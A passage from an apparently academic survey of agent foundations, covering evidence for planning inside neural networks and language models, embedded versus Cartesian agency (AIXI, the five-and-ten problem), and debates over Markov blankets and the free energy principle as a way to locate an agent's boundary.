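The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from examples where the network seemed to drop a route that would not work.

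In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm that a neural network uses to play Sokoban. Some of the network's connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. The same connections extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

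This is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone designing it to. But the network doesn't fit Wentworth's description well, because the connections that model the world also do the searching. The experiments also don't show a separate representation of the goal, since the targets are visible on the board and the interventions changed the network's route but not its goal. A search process in Wentworth's sense would also have to accept other goals.

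### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising until it needed a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this improvisation with planning, in which the model represents the rhyming word in advance and that representation affects the words leading up to it.

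In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed its internal features for "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few examples from a closed model and that other researchers can't reproduce it.

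Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They changed the internal values at a single token near the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. All but some of the weakest rhymers then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The researchers also removed the last word from the second lines of ordinary couplets and asked each model to fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line already led towards it. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

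Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They copied the internal values at the line break from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and changing just five attention heads had almost as large an effect. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero. In large models, a classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from the values at the line break, but most of these models didn't use that information and relied instead on the last word of the first line.

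This may explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues applied their change wherever it worked best, which was often at that last word. Changing how a model represents the last word is much like giving it a different line to rhyme with, so a new rhyme at the end of the couplet does not prove that the model had already chosen a rhyme.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether the Qwen-3 models do both parts of planning, which are producing an intended word and preparing for it with the words before it. By changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, they got the larger models to produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had prepared for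 it.

They found clearer planning over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five models whose features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Making those features five times as strong greatly improved results on examples where the models had wrongly chosen "a".

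### Look-up tables of shallow circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 post, argues that language models are capable without having much agent structure. Its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but thinks current models mostly don't. The post proposes that a network contains an enormous number of small circuits, each able to do only a few steps of computation in a row, and that a quick, shallow process picks the circuits that suit the problem. This would explain why models seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to devise a complicated new one. The author also says that models' misbehaviour looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

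The post acknowledges that written reasoning complicates this account. A model that writes out its thoughts can use each step as input to the next, which allows far more steps in a row. The post suggests that search would still be difficult because each step must fit into a single token, which carries about ten bits. Commenters replied that a model can also draw on its internal values from earlier tokens, which hold much more than ten bits. Others pointed out that people also have limited short-term memory and rely mostly on heuristics, and that simple circuits can be combined to form almost any program.

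The reply about combining circuits seems the strongest. The chess network has only 15 layers and processes each position once, yet it looks ahead, so limited depth doesn't rule out planning. A language model can't be a look-up table in Harwood's sense, because it can respond to far more possible inputs than it could store. But the idea of many separate circuits fits one of Hanna and Ameisen's conclusions, that the models' planning abilities are piecemeal. They found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming.

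*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a related theory, that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. Researchers could test this without looking inside a model. If the theory is right, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's, for example in a version of chess with slightly different rules. Researchers would need to choose a measure of similarity in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar enough.

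## Why is it hard to separate an agent from its environment?

Anyone who looks for a plan or a world model inside a system must first decide what counts as inside. This is easy for a chess network, which is a file of numbers that receives a position as input. It is harder for an animal or a courier robot, whose surroundings can damage or alter it.

### The Cartesian picture

Most theories of rational choice assume a clean separation between agent and environment. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual version, in which the two are separate computing machines that exchange only observations and actions. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is Cartesian. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches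 the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their brain.

The Cartesian model fails when something affects the agent other than through its observations. Suppose the courier robot holds an anvil over its own computer. In the model, dropping the anvil can only change what the robot observes next. The robot might expect a dark screen or a low reward, but it can't represent the possibility that it will stop observing altogether. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how a person thinks as well as what they see.

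According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips, yet remain certain that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories. Hutter suggests that a human reduce AIXI's reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. This could work for dangers the trainers have thought of. But it would teach AIXI only that lifting anvils is followed by low reward, so it might not help with other kinds of danger.

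An environment that can predict the agent causes a different problem. In AIXI's framework, the environment's response can depend on the agent's actions, but not on the policy that selects them. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains that this prevents anything in the environment from exploiting its understanding of AIXI, as Newcomb's predictor would. A second AIXI in the environment is also a problem, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer program could generate, and no program can run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the true environment would then not be among AIXI's hypotheses.

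One repair gives the agent and its environment access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. With this oracle, AIXI can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

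A more direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. This version can fail even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a repeat. The probabilities it assigns may add up to less than 1, and rescaling them to add up to 1 solves the problem in all deterministic environments. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and it isn't known whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

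### Agents inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, as every real agent does. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy "embedded" and describe several things they lack.

Emmy has no given function from actions to outcomes. Alexei can treat the game as a function that takes in button presses and returns pictures, so he can compare the results of different presses. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, and she will make only one. If she already knows that she won't take action A, then A has probability zero, and the usual formula for the probability of a result B given A is

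P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

which is undefined.

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can choose when it reasons about its own actions. A program that knows its own code can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more. The reason involves the statement P: "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

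1. If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5.
2. P would then be true. The first half is true because the 5 is worth 5. The second half is true because the program doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.
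5. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

People take the $10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we lack a good theory of how people do it. They don't predict that intelligent machines will make the agent's mistake. One possible remedy is for the agent to try each action at random now and then and learn from the results. But a random action may have different results from a habitual one. For example, an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character may not foresee that a future security guard will steal once at random, but would refuse to hire someone who steals habitually.

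The choice of boundary matters when an agent has copies. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will act alike. Demski and Garrabrant observe that each robot might think it controls both actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

Emmy's world model also has to be smaller than the world. A complete model would include Emmy, and therefore the model itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this limit by treating the agent as a small machine that the environment simulates. The number of the machine's internal states limits its memory and computing capacity. This limit undermines standard Bayesian learning, which starts with a list of possible worlds and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. If the true world isn't on the list, the probabilities may swing back and forth forever.

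Even if an agent has enough room for a model of its environment, the model's accuracy may depend on who sees it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map of the road can be right.

Finally, Emmy consists of parts that can change. She can learn, improve herself or build a successor, so she has to trust future versions of herself whose actions she can't predict in detail. She also has to make sure her parts don't work against one another. If she gives one part the goal of making money for her other projects, it might suggest plans that make money but ruin those projects.

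### Drawing the line by control

Reinforcement learning has a practical convention, set out in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, that anything an agent can't change at will is part of its environment. By this rule, the courier robot's motors and battery belong to the environment. So does its reward, even if a chip inside the robot calculates it, because the reward defines the task. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, so the motors are outside it even if the agent knows exactly how they work.

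This is useful for an engineer who has already chosen a controller and wants to give it a task. It is less useful for finding the agents in an unfamiliar system, because we have to pick out an agent before we can ask what it controls. It also leaves the anvil problem unsolved. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that the traditional framework makes the agent immortal and gives it resources that don't depend on the environment's.

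Jiang showed that value functions depend on where engineers draw the line between agent and environment. We can adapt Jiang's example to the courier robot. Suppose a filter turns the robot's colour pictures grey before they reach its learning program. At one gate, a green lamp means a reward of 1 and a red lamp means 0. The two are equally common, and the robot can only drive up. The lamps look the same in grey, so the program estimates the reward at 0.5 every time.

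If the filter is part of the environment, there is only one situation, which pays 1 half the time. The estimate is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the filter is part of the agent, there are two situations, worth 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in both. The theorem then subtracts twice the square root of the average squared error, so it guarantees only

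0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5

which is lower than any reward the robot could receive. Yet the program, its data and its behaviour are the same in both cases.

The best policy can also depend on the boundary. Suppose the robot trains in a simulation with two buildings, an office and a warehouse. Each has a left door and a right door, and a random number generator decides which one is unlocked. The left door is unlocked on 90% of visits to the office and 60% of visits to the warehouse. The robot chooses a building and can try only one door. We can draw the boundary around the computer's memory, so that the agent receives everything in it, including the generator's state. Or we can draw the boundary after the step that turns the memory into a picture, so that the agent receives only the picture.

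| What the agent receives | Best policy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole memory, including the generator | Go to either building and use the unlocked door | 100% |
| Picture only | Go to the office and try the left door | 90% |

This matters if engineers use the first policy to teach a robot that sees only the picture. Going to the office gives the teacher no advantage, so it might always go to the warehouse. A robot that copied this choice could succeed at most 60% of the time. Jiang proves that a teacher's demonstrations can be completely useless for this reason. Researchers have run a similar risk in practice by training networks on game screens to imitate a search program that could copy the game's memory.

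A policy's success rate doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If "go to the office and try the left door" succeeds 90% of the time, an engineer can check this by running the policy many times, wherever the boundary is. But the boundary affects which policy is best, because it determines which other policies were available. To call an agent's behaviour optimal, we therefore have to specify what information it could have used.

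Jiang also shows that ordinary data may not reveal whether a learner's assumptions about its value function are correct. If every situation occurs only once, a random reward looks the same as one that depends on details the learner ignores. Theories that depend on where the boundary is drawn are often mathematically simpler, and Jiang does not recommend giving them up. But Jiang also proves guarantees for a common learning algorithm that hold wherever the boundary is drawn.

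### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that part of a person's mind can be outside their body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries to record useful information, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, so they conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

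"The Extended Mind" does not count every source of information as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it says without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A library book he had never opened would not qualify.

The main objection, from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that Clark and Chalmers confuse interacting with a mind and being part of one. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but this doesn't mean that the expansion extends into the room. In the same way, Otto's use of his notebook might show only that his mind depends on it.

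The objection shows that a close connection isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers also rely on the similarity between what the notebook does and what memory does. Philosophers still dispute how similar the two must be. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) holds that the computation behind intelligence takes place both in the agent and in its environment. Adams and Aizawa could accept this, because a process can involve things outside an agent without making them part of the agent.

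The choice affects how we describe a theft of the notebook. If the notebook belongs to Otto's environment, the thief has deprived him of a source of observations, which a Cartesian model can represent. If it is part of Otto, the thief has removed some of his memory, which such a model can't represent. The control rule doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of Otto, since he can write what he likes in it but can't stop someone else from taking it.

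### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring try to do without a fixed boundary. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version is. The agent no longer needs separate channels for observations and actions, because the environment can write directly into its memory. They then have the environment run the agent too, so the agent can't use more computing power than the environment supplies.

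Let π_t be the agent's entire content at time t. The value of a history is

V(π_1…π_(t−1)) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π_t next, u is the utility of the history up to that point, and γ_t is the weight given to that step. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those no longer than a chosen limit.

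One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern that serves as its "heart", which moving patterns called gliders can destroy. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. If only the next two steps count, with a weight of 0.5 each, a design with an 80% chance of surviving each step has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. A design that always survives the first step and has a 50% chance of surviving the second is better, with a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

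In this framework, an anvil falling on the agent is one of many events that can change π_t. The same equation covers injury, death, drugs and shortages of computing power. The agent can also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring note that after the first step, π_t may be only a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function uses.

The framework still needs a starting boundary, because someone has to choose which cells make up the first version of the agent. It also needs a utility function and an estimate of how the universe behaves, which Orseau and Ring admit we greatly lack. They say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. Demski and Garrabrant therefore object that the theory relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside.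 This seems a serious limitation, because the equation ranks agents without explaining how an agent should reason. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework may capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is useful, because it assumes so little.

It is still hard for an agent to reason about an environment that contains it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In its model, simple ways of reasoning about those versions can lead the agent to put off an important task forever.

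### Which programs is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, consider the problem from the agent's point of view. They object that a Cartesian agent needs "bridge rules" to connect physics with its experience, for example to translate the state of the universe into the pixels of its camera. These rules can make absurd theories look simple. "The laws of physics change whenever the camera goes black" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, though it would take much longer to state in a theory about particles. A Cartesian agent might therefore take it seriously and worry that covering its camera would change physics.

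"Infra-Bayesian physicalism" replaces the question of where the agent is with that of which programs the universe is running. A hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the output of every program in a finite set. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about the programs' outputs the physical world reflects. The agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs that code.

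In the simplest case, one program outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 1, and with probability 0.2 if it were 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, and the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 that the universe is not running the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be on for either output, this limit would be 1. The transform never proves that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal some effect of its output.

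This method requires the agent to be uncertain about what programs output. If it were sure that 2 + 2 = 4, it couldn't ask how the world would differ if the answer were 5. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and judges each policy by its worst expected result. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

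The theory gives an observer no special place in the physical world, and it applies to copies of the agent because they all run the same program. It also offers a way to avoid ontological crises. The agent values computations rather than particular physical objects, so it can keep its preferences when its theory of physics changes.

But the theory requires the agent to prefer that the universe run more computations, other things being equal. The destruction of everything the agent cares about is then always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of its world can never make things worse. Yet many people can imagine lives or worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may contain a mistake, or that we should accept the strange conclusion.

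The theory also keeps part of the Cartesian picture. It starts with fixed sets of actions and observations, and someone has to specify which program is the agent. The boundary no longer runs through physical space, but the agent's program still has inputs and outputs.

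## Can an agent's boundary be found in statistical dependence?

Theories of embedded agents still need someone to specify where the agent starts, for example by choosing its cells or its program. Another approach is to look for the boundary in statistical dependence. An agent's inside and outside affect each other only through what lies between them, such as skin, sensors or motors. If we knew the state of everything in between, learning about the outside shouldn't help us predict the inside any better. We might therefore be able to find the boundary from data instead of choosing it ourselves.

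### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for the variables Z if, once we know B, Z is statistically independent of all the remaining variables S:

p(z, s | b) = p(z | b) × p(s | b)

Some authors use the term only for the smallest such set. In a network of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

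Suppose the courier robot has a rain sensor and a memory. It rains half the time, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. The memory stores the sensor's reading correctly 90% of the time and has no other connection to the weather.

| What we know | Chance that the memory holds "rain" |
|---|---|
| It is raining | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| It is dry | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| The sensor reads "rain" and it is raining | 0.9 |
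| The sensor reads "rain" and it is dry | 0.9 |

Knowing the weather helps us predict what is in the memory, but it adds nothing once we know the sensor's reading. The sensor is therefore a blanket separating the memory (internal) from the weather (external). If water leaked through the casing into the memory chip, the sensor would no longer be a blanket, because rain could change the memory while the reading stayed the same.

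### The free energy principle

Karl Friston made Markov blankets the basis of a theory of living things and, eventually, of anything that persists. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr stipulate that a "thing" is something with a Markov blanket. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. In a bacterium, for example, the sensory states could be the states of the cell membrane, and the active states could be the states of the protein filaments underneath it.

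The theory also assumes that the system has reached a steady state, in which the overall probabilities of its states no longer change, although energy still flows through it. Each blanket state then corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability for each external state. The theory pairs the two and treats the average internal state as a "belief" about the outside. For example, when the robot's sensor reads "rain", the chance of rain is 0.9 and the memory most probably holds "rain". In the theory's terms, a memory of "rain" encodes the belief that rain has a probability of 0.9.

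Free energy measures how well a belief q fits the blanket state b:

F = −log p(b) + D(q(external) ‖ p(external | b))

The first term is the surprise of the blanket state, which is high for rare states. The second is the distance between the belief and the correct probabilities, which is zero only if they are equal. The sensor reads "rain" half the time, so the surprise is 1 bit. F is 1 bit if the memory encodes the correct probability of rain, 0.9, and about 1.74 bits if it encodes an even chance.

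According to the free energy principle, internal and active states change, on average, in ways that reduce free energy. The inside then looks as though it is inferring what is outside and acting to obtain evidence that it exists. If this were true of everything with a Markov blanket, finding a blanket would mean finding something very like an agent.

### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers used two different definitions of the blanket. Under the causal definition, internal and external states never influence each other directly, while under the statistical definition, they are independent in the steady state given the blanket's present state. They proved that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one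 internal variable. The internal and external variables don't influence each other directly, but their correlation is still about 0.15 given the present values of the other two.

This can happen because the present state of a blanket need not record its past. Suppose a shower passed an hour ago. The robot's sensor now reads "dry", but the robot's memory still holds a record of the shower, and the road still has puddles. Someone who knew only the present reading could learn about the puddles by checking the robot's memory.

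Biehl and colleagues also give counterexamples to a central claim of Friston's original argument, that we can always describe the internal and active states as reducing the free energy of beliefs that the internal states encode. Even where this description works, the beliefs may be badly wrong. Friston argued that the distance between the beliefs and the correct probabilities must be zero because changes in the internal and active states leave it unchanged, but an unchanging distance can be any size.

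Later versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. This avoids these counterexamples, but the blanket alone determines the most likely internal state, so it isn't clear why the belief should belong to the inside. When the robot's sensor reads "rain", the most likely memory is "rain", even on the one occasion in ten when the memory holds "dry".

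In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept some of these points. They say the principle applies only where both blanket conditions hold, which early versions did not make explicit. They treat the distance between the beliefs and the correct probabilities as the difference between exact and approximate inference. The reply narrows the theory enough to avoid some counterexamples. But if the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities, calling them the result of approximate inference explains very little.

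### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the theory on some of the simplest systems it could apply to, in which all influences are linear and weak. Most of these systems have no exact blanket, but many come close. If each group of states is a single variable and every influence between groups has a strength of 0.1, their formula leaves a correlation of only about 0.005 between inside and outside. (The influences in the earlier counterexample had a strength of two-thirds.)

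Living things are out of equilibrium, so some of their changes go round in cycles, like water in a whirlpool. The derivation also requires that these cycles do not connect different groups of states. In the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, this condition holds only if every influence between groups is matched by an equal influence in return. Organisms rarely interact with their surroundings so evenly. For example, an eye responds to the sun without affecting it.

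The condition also forces the groups into a chain, in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. The robot's sensor could then affect its memory only through its motors. Biehl and colleagues derived the same chain from similar conditions, and they doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names for the two middle groups.

Aguilera and colleagues also argue that we can learn little about behaviour from the theory even when its conditions hold. Free energy describes how a system changes on average across all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, but what the system does on one occasion also depends on its history. They compare this to knowing that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which doesn't help us much in predicting what any one organism will do. In one of their examples, a system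 spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it.

Defenders of the theory accept much of the critique's mathematics. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that the absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket, and work out when it does. They expect blankets to be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, because the terms that would break the blanket then probably vanish. They leave testing whether realistic models meet this condition to future work. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, considers the critique's derivations largely correct but doesn't think they defeat the theory, and conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would avoid the problems.

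A path-based blanket solves the puddle problem. If we knew everything the sensor had ever read and every action the robot had taken, we could learn nothing more about the road from the robot's memory.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a different objection, by Raja and colleagues, that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The probability of finding a soft blanket in a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. This makes the theory more general, but it also makes blankets less useful for finding agents, because nearly every large system would contain one, whether or not it was an agent.

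### From a graph to a surface

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating Markov blankets as physical boundaries. Pearl's blankets are properties of a graph that someone has drawn to represent a system, but Friston treats them as parts of the system itself. This needs a separate argument that the graph contains the right variables, because the definition of a blanket can't establish that.

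Rain affects the lens of the robot's sensor, which affects the sensor's reading, which affects the voltage in a wire, which affects the robot's memory. In a graph with all these variables, the lens, the reading or the voltage alone is enough to separate the memory from the rain. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the robot begins at the lens or at the wire, and the robot can't begin at the lens if the graph leaves the lens out.

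*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the theory to product design, distinguishes the mathematical definition of a blanket from Friston's interpretation of it. Its example is a cup, whose blanket consists of the wall, the rim and the handle, since all influence between the inside and the outside must pass through them. The mathematical definition requires only that the inside and the outside be independent given the blanket. On Friston's interpretation, the blanket is also the surface that makes the cup a separate thing.

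One commentator on Bruineberg and colleagues replied that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. We may need extra assumptions to choose between boundaries, the commentator argued, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary or the boundary merely a useful fiction. This is a fair reply to the demand for a single boundary, but if we need extra assumptions to choose one, we can't identify the agent from the statistics alone.

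In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark welcomes the variety of possible blankets. He is answering the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that the mind begins where the senses deliver their input and ends where commands leave, mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, Otto's notebook is outside his mind. Clark replies that a body contains many blankets, one inside another. Each microbe living in it has its own blanket, and a spider together with its web is a larger system of the same general kind. Which blanket matters depends on what we want to explain. The notebook can be outside a blanket around Otto's body and inside a larger one around both.

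Blankets can also change during an agent's life. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly has no single blanket throughout, but it remains the same animal. Clark therefore takes a persisting agent to be a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries.

This answers Hohwy's claim that the blanket excludes the notebook, but it doesn't show that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Clark himself says that restating such questions in terms of blankets doesn't help answer them, because we would still have to decide which blanket surrounds the mind.

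### Flames and cells

Friston wrote in 2013 that the surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket but that a candle flame can't have one, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecules at its surface almost instantly. But organisms exchange matter with their surroundings too, only more slowly. If a blanket had to consist of particular molecules, a cell would eventually lose its blanket as well.

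*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the blanket move through matter. For example, the boundary of a flame travelling along a fuse is wherever the temperature reaches the point of ignition. The material at that point keeps changing, but the boundary lasts as long as the flame does. Similarly, a cell can keep its boundary while new molecules replace the old ones.

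They also built an algorithm that looks for such boundaries in data. At each moment it labels every element of a system as part of the object, the boundary or the environment. An element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the object to the environment. The algorithm also learns equations for how the three groups change, in which the object and the environment interact only through the boundary. It looks for the simplest combination of labels and equations that explains the data. Simplicity is essential because every element has a blanket at every moment, so most blankets don't correspond to anything we would call an object.

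Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames. The best solution labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. Some runs labelled the burnt section behind the flame as the object, but those solutions scored worse.

Another test used Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end makes another swing out at the other. The algorithm often found one of two solutions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, the stationary balls are the environment, and a boundary exists only briefly, during collisions. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary between a moving ball on the left and a moving ball on the right. Both descriptions make sense, so the data allow more than one reasonable boundary even for five balls.

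In a simulated cell, the algorithm found five objects: an early disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It labeled earlier and later forms of the same part as different objects, whereas a biologist would want to follow one membrane as it develops.

Beck and Ramstead say that good labels are useful for prediction, and they don't claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance. They count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside. A robot that plans and a robot that uses a lookup table would therefore be the same type if they behaved identically. The method can suggest where a system ends, but not whether the system contains a world model or a search process.

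The recent paper *The World Is Bigger!* builds an explicit boundary into its model of an embedded agent instead of trying to discover one, and compares that boundary to a Markov blanket.

### What a boundary does for an organism

A flame has a blanket in Beck and Ramstead's sense, but few people would call it an agent. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) accept that the free energy principle also covers pendulums and Watt governors, which regulate the speed of steam engines. We can describe two pendulums that fall into step as inferring each other's states, but this is only a description, and neither pendulum can change its relation to its surroundings.

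A bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons. It also produces the parts that keep it alive, including its membrane, and would fall apart if it stopped. On this view, a boundary is a sign of agency when the organism maintains it and controls what crosses it. This criterion separates a bacterium from a flame more clearly than a Markov blanket does. A flame also sustains itself, since its heat ignites more fuel, but it can't move away from a draught that would blow it out.

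Critics doubt that the free energy principle can describe such organisms. They argue that a system's history stops affecting it once it returns to its steady state, whereas organisms learn new skills and go through changes such as metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, and that its past can affect how it moves. They think the principle could cover such systems but know of no formal models that do so yet.

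### Boundaries that leak

No physical boundary is perfect, so Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 to measure how much each boundary leaks. He describes boundaries as directed Markov blankets. Each boundary has a passive part P, which receives inputs, and an active part A, which produces outputs. Together they separate the inside, V (for "viscera"), from the environment, E. Scott Garrabrant has compared these boundaries with Cartesian frames, which describe a world as the joint result of an agent's option and an environment's state.

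Critch measures leakage in both directions:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X and Y share once we know Z, and the prime marks the next moment. Infiltration is influence that enters without passing through the passive part, and exfiltration is influence that leaves without passing through the active part. For example, exfiltration occurs if stray radio signals from the robot's chips reveal the contents of its memory.

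The leaky casing is an example of infiltration. Suppose that when it rains but the sensor reads "dry", water in the chip makes the memory store "rain" half the time instead of one time in ten. The weather then provides about 0.03 bits of information about the memory beyond what the sensor's reading provides, whereas it would provide none if the casing were watertight.

These measures let us compare boundaries and detect when one is failing. An anvil crushing the robot's computer would count as massive infiltration, whereas a Cartesian model can't represent it. But someone still has to propose a division into four parts before calculating the leakage. Low leakage also doesn't show that something is an agent, since a sealed box of sand would have very little.

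### Noise between the agent and its surroundings

John Wentworth's proposal starts from the idea that almost none of the detail in one system affects another system far away. The plasma in a star moves in extremely complicated ways, but to predict how two distant stars affect each other, an astronomer needs only a short summary of each, such as its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre. Noise in the variables between the two systems obscures most of the remaining detail.

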